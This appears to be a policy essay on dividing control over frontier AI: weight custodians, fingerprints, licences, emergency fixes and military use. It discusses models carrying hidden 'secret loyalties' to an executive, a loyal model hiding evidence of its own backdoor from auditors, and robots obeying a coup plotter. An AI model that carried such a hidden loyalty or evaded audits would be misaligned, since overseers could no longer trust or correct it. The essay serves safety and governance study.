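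After training, the developer would compute a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from all the weights, and give copies to the custodian and the auditor. Any later change to the weights would produce a different fingerprint, so nobody could secretly add a loyalty afterwards. The fingerprint would not reveal one that was already there.

The design works reasonably well here while people still do the work. If the chief executive had replaced the data, code and testing teams with AI systems that obeyed him, the teams would be separate in name only. Forethought therefore wants different human teams to control different stages even after AI can do all the development. The auditor should also use another company's AI to search the data, since a secretly loyal model could overlook evidence of its own loyalty.

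### The government demands unrestricted use

The Defense Department tells the developer to remove the model's refusals, much as it asked Anthropic to accept any lawful use. The department has a respectable case. A retired general argued in Fortune (2026) that private companies now have "effective veto power" over how the country uses AI, and that a constitutional republic could not sustain this. The Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that the government should be able to stop a system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and continue essential work during a dispute with the supplier. Wei and Shu would test each military system by asking whether the mission could continue after a supplier changed its policy or withdrew.

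The design could meet most of these demands. The military could keep a licensed version, and the developer could not change or withdraw it during an operation. But Wei and Shu also want the state to control what a model refuses. A department that can both use a model and rewrite its refusals holds two powers that the design tries to separate. The department would have to sign for each safeguard removed, and neither its signature nor the developer's consent could permit a use that Congress had banned.

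This protection is weaker than the one against the chief executive. The committees would learn of an authorisation but could not cancel it. Officials could read a ban narrowly and classify their reasoning. A government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself, which Forethought found somewhat reassuring, but the supply-chain designation of Anthropic has since shown that a government can punish a supplier for insisting on those terms.

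A department could also avoid conditions on developers by using a model with public weights, as DOGE did with Llama. To limit the government, Congress would therefore have to regulate what officials do with any model.

### A safety fix cannot wait

A hospital group reports on a Saturday night that a released model is helping criminals break into its network. The developer has a fix within an hour, but the licensing office is closed until Monday. If every change needed full approval, the dangerous version would keep running all weekend.

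Restricting a model should be easier than expanding what it can do. The developer, the custodian and the licensing office could each suspend a function or restore an earlier approved version on their own. The developer and custodian could together install new weights, but these would expire after 72 hours unless the licensing office confirmed them.

Restoring an earlier version of a model will often be better than switching it off, since hospitals, for example, might be using it to read scans. Wei and Shu warn that a system that shuts down safely is still fragile if nothing can take its place.

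Emergency procedures tend to become normal ones, as the Atomic Energy Commission learned when a commander's declaration of an emergency became enough to release its weapons. A developer might call an ordinary upgrade a safety fix to avoid a review. Even an honest fix could do harm, because further training can produce a model that breaks its original rules. The auditor should review every emergency change and publish how many there were. A suspension by one body should also expire after a few days, so that an official can't use it to cripple a company he dislikes.

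### An ally takes over one office

A President could fire the head of the licensing office and appoint a friend who would approve whatever the President wanted. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't prevent this. The friend could license a model that his staff thought unsafe, but he could not obtain the weights without the custodian's key or stop the auditor from telling Congress what had happened.

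The official who renews licences could hurt a rival company by doing nothing, since its licence would lapse after six months. Britain's military law expires only if Parliament fails to approve its renewal, which everyone can see, but a licence might lapse because one official did not open a file. The law should require the official to give written reasons for refusing a renewal, let the company go to court, and keep the old licence in force for a short time while a judge considers the case.

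The developer might try to get an ally appointed as custodian, which would give it both keys. A waiting period would exclude someone who had just left the company, but not an old friend or a person hoping for a job there later.

Applying a waiting period to everyone would also leave the overseers less able to spot problems, because few people understand how to train a frontier model and many of them work for the companies that need overseeing. It seems better to apply it only to the heads of the oversight bodies, including acting heads, whom the Pentagon's waiting period does not cover.

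The design can survive the loss of one office, but it would fail under a president who controlled the licensing office, had a congressional majority willing to choose a compliant auditor, and could frighten the custodian.

### Copies, employers and legislatures

Stealing a bomb removes it from storage, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. The custodian might never notice and could not get the copy back. The copy would still need a great deal of computing power to do the work of thousands of people, so records of who is using that much could expose a plot even after the weights had been copied. Davidson told AXRP that such monitoring would help against both human plotters and AI systems acting on their own. It would help less against a small copy used for a single break-in, and custody offers no protection when developers publish a model's weights.

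The nuclear comparison might suggest having one national custodian or even one national AI project. Forethought advises against a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because no outsider would have comparable AI to check it with. Supporters of a single project reply that it could protect the weights better and would have no domestic rival to race. Davidson thinks a carefully designed single project might still be safer than the present arrangement, in which little restrains the companies, but he prefers several regulated companies. Giving each developer its own custodian fits that preference and avoids keeping all the keys in one place.

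Another difficulty is that all of a developer's teams work for the same chief executive, who can promote cooperative managers and move difficult ones. Goldwater-Nichols has the same weakness, since both of its chains lead to one Secretary of Defense. Separate teams can catch a careless engineer or a lone saboteur, but restraining the chief executive requires someone the chief executive can't fire. The chief executive shouldn't pay the custodian directly either, so a levy on all developers could fund the custodians, much as bank levies fund some financial regulators.

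Competing companies could also check each other. Davidson proposes that two companies train their models separately and search each other's models for secret loyalties. This works only if the companies are independent. Forethought warns that several weapons makers could share one hidden flaw if they all used the same company's AI to design their products.

Congress can threaten to stop paying an army, but a company with customers and investors doesn't need Congress's money. Congress would instead have to forbid the company to act without permission, and recent proposals would not do that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline,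 the developer could release the model without the evaluation.

An expiring licence would reverse that default, since an unfinished review would keep the model off the market. But an understaffed office would then delay safe models as well as dangerous ones, and developers could fairly object. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with only about five frontier developers, having the government assess models could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

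Getting such a law passed may be harder than designing it. Rozenshtein wants Congress to approve the government's use of highly capable AI in advance, an independent inspector general, and more technical experts working for Congress. He is doubtful about these proposals because a president can veto limits on his power or interpret them narrowly, and each party likes presidential power when it holds the office. The bill most likely to pass would restrain the companies but not the President, so it would deal with the hidden loyalty but do little about the robot army.

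Dividing authority would also slow ordinary research. Technical staff retrain models constantly, and asking a custodian for a key each time would nearly halt their work. Forethought concedes that security measures can reduce productivity, and that a leader who wants to remove them will use this as an excuse. The design above therefore requires the second key only for approved weights and for running the model without safeguards. This lets researchers keep working but leaves experimental models less protected, even though a secret loyalty could start in one of them. Better monitoring might narrow this gap.

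### When nobody is left to refuse

The laws dividing military command often worked because someone hesitated. In Seoul in 2024, an officer delayed helicopters because nobody would tell him the purpose of their flight. An AI system in his place would have cleared them immediately unless someone had trained it to ask about the purpose first.

Forethought proposes training military AI to refuse unlawful orders, even when a commander insists they are legal. Military systems now follow instructions, and their human operators judge whether those instructions are lawful. Officers may not want to give that judgment to a machine, especially one that might refuse a lawful order during a battle.

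On AXRP, Filan doubted that it is always clear how to follow the law, or always desirable to do so. The US Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force, and the American colonists broke the law by declaring independence. Davidson accepted that an AI system that followed current law too closely might prevent too much change. He suggested that AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith.

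This might settle easy cases, but it would have been little help in Los Angeles in 2025, where a judge rejected the Defense Department's view of crowd control only after the troops had acted on it. Robots trained on that view would have controlled the crowds without objecting. The mistake could also have spread further than one badly advised soldier's, because every robot running the same model could have made it.

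Training robots to do nothing when the law is unclear would not be enough either. South Korea's president needed the soldiers who were slow to carry out his orders, so their delay hurt him. A coup plotter who controlled a tenth of a robot army would only need the other robots not to intervene. Stopping the plotter's robots would require something like a second company's AI in each robot, or the remote off-switches that Forethought proposes, which would not depend on the robot's own judgment. But whoever held the switches could also disable the army during an invasion, so control of the switches would need to be divided too.

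Forethought more tentatively suggests that only human soldiers should respond to any rebellion by a country's own citizens. Human soldiers can refuse orders, and a coup would most need their cooperation in putting down such a rebellion. The country would also have to keep enough human soldiers at home to make a difference if someone broke the rule and deployed robots.
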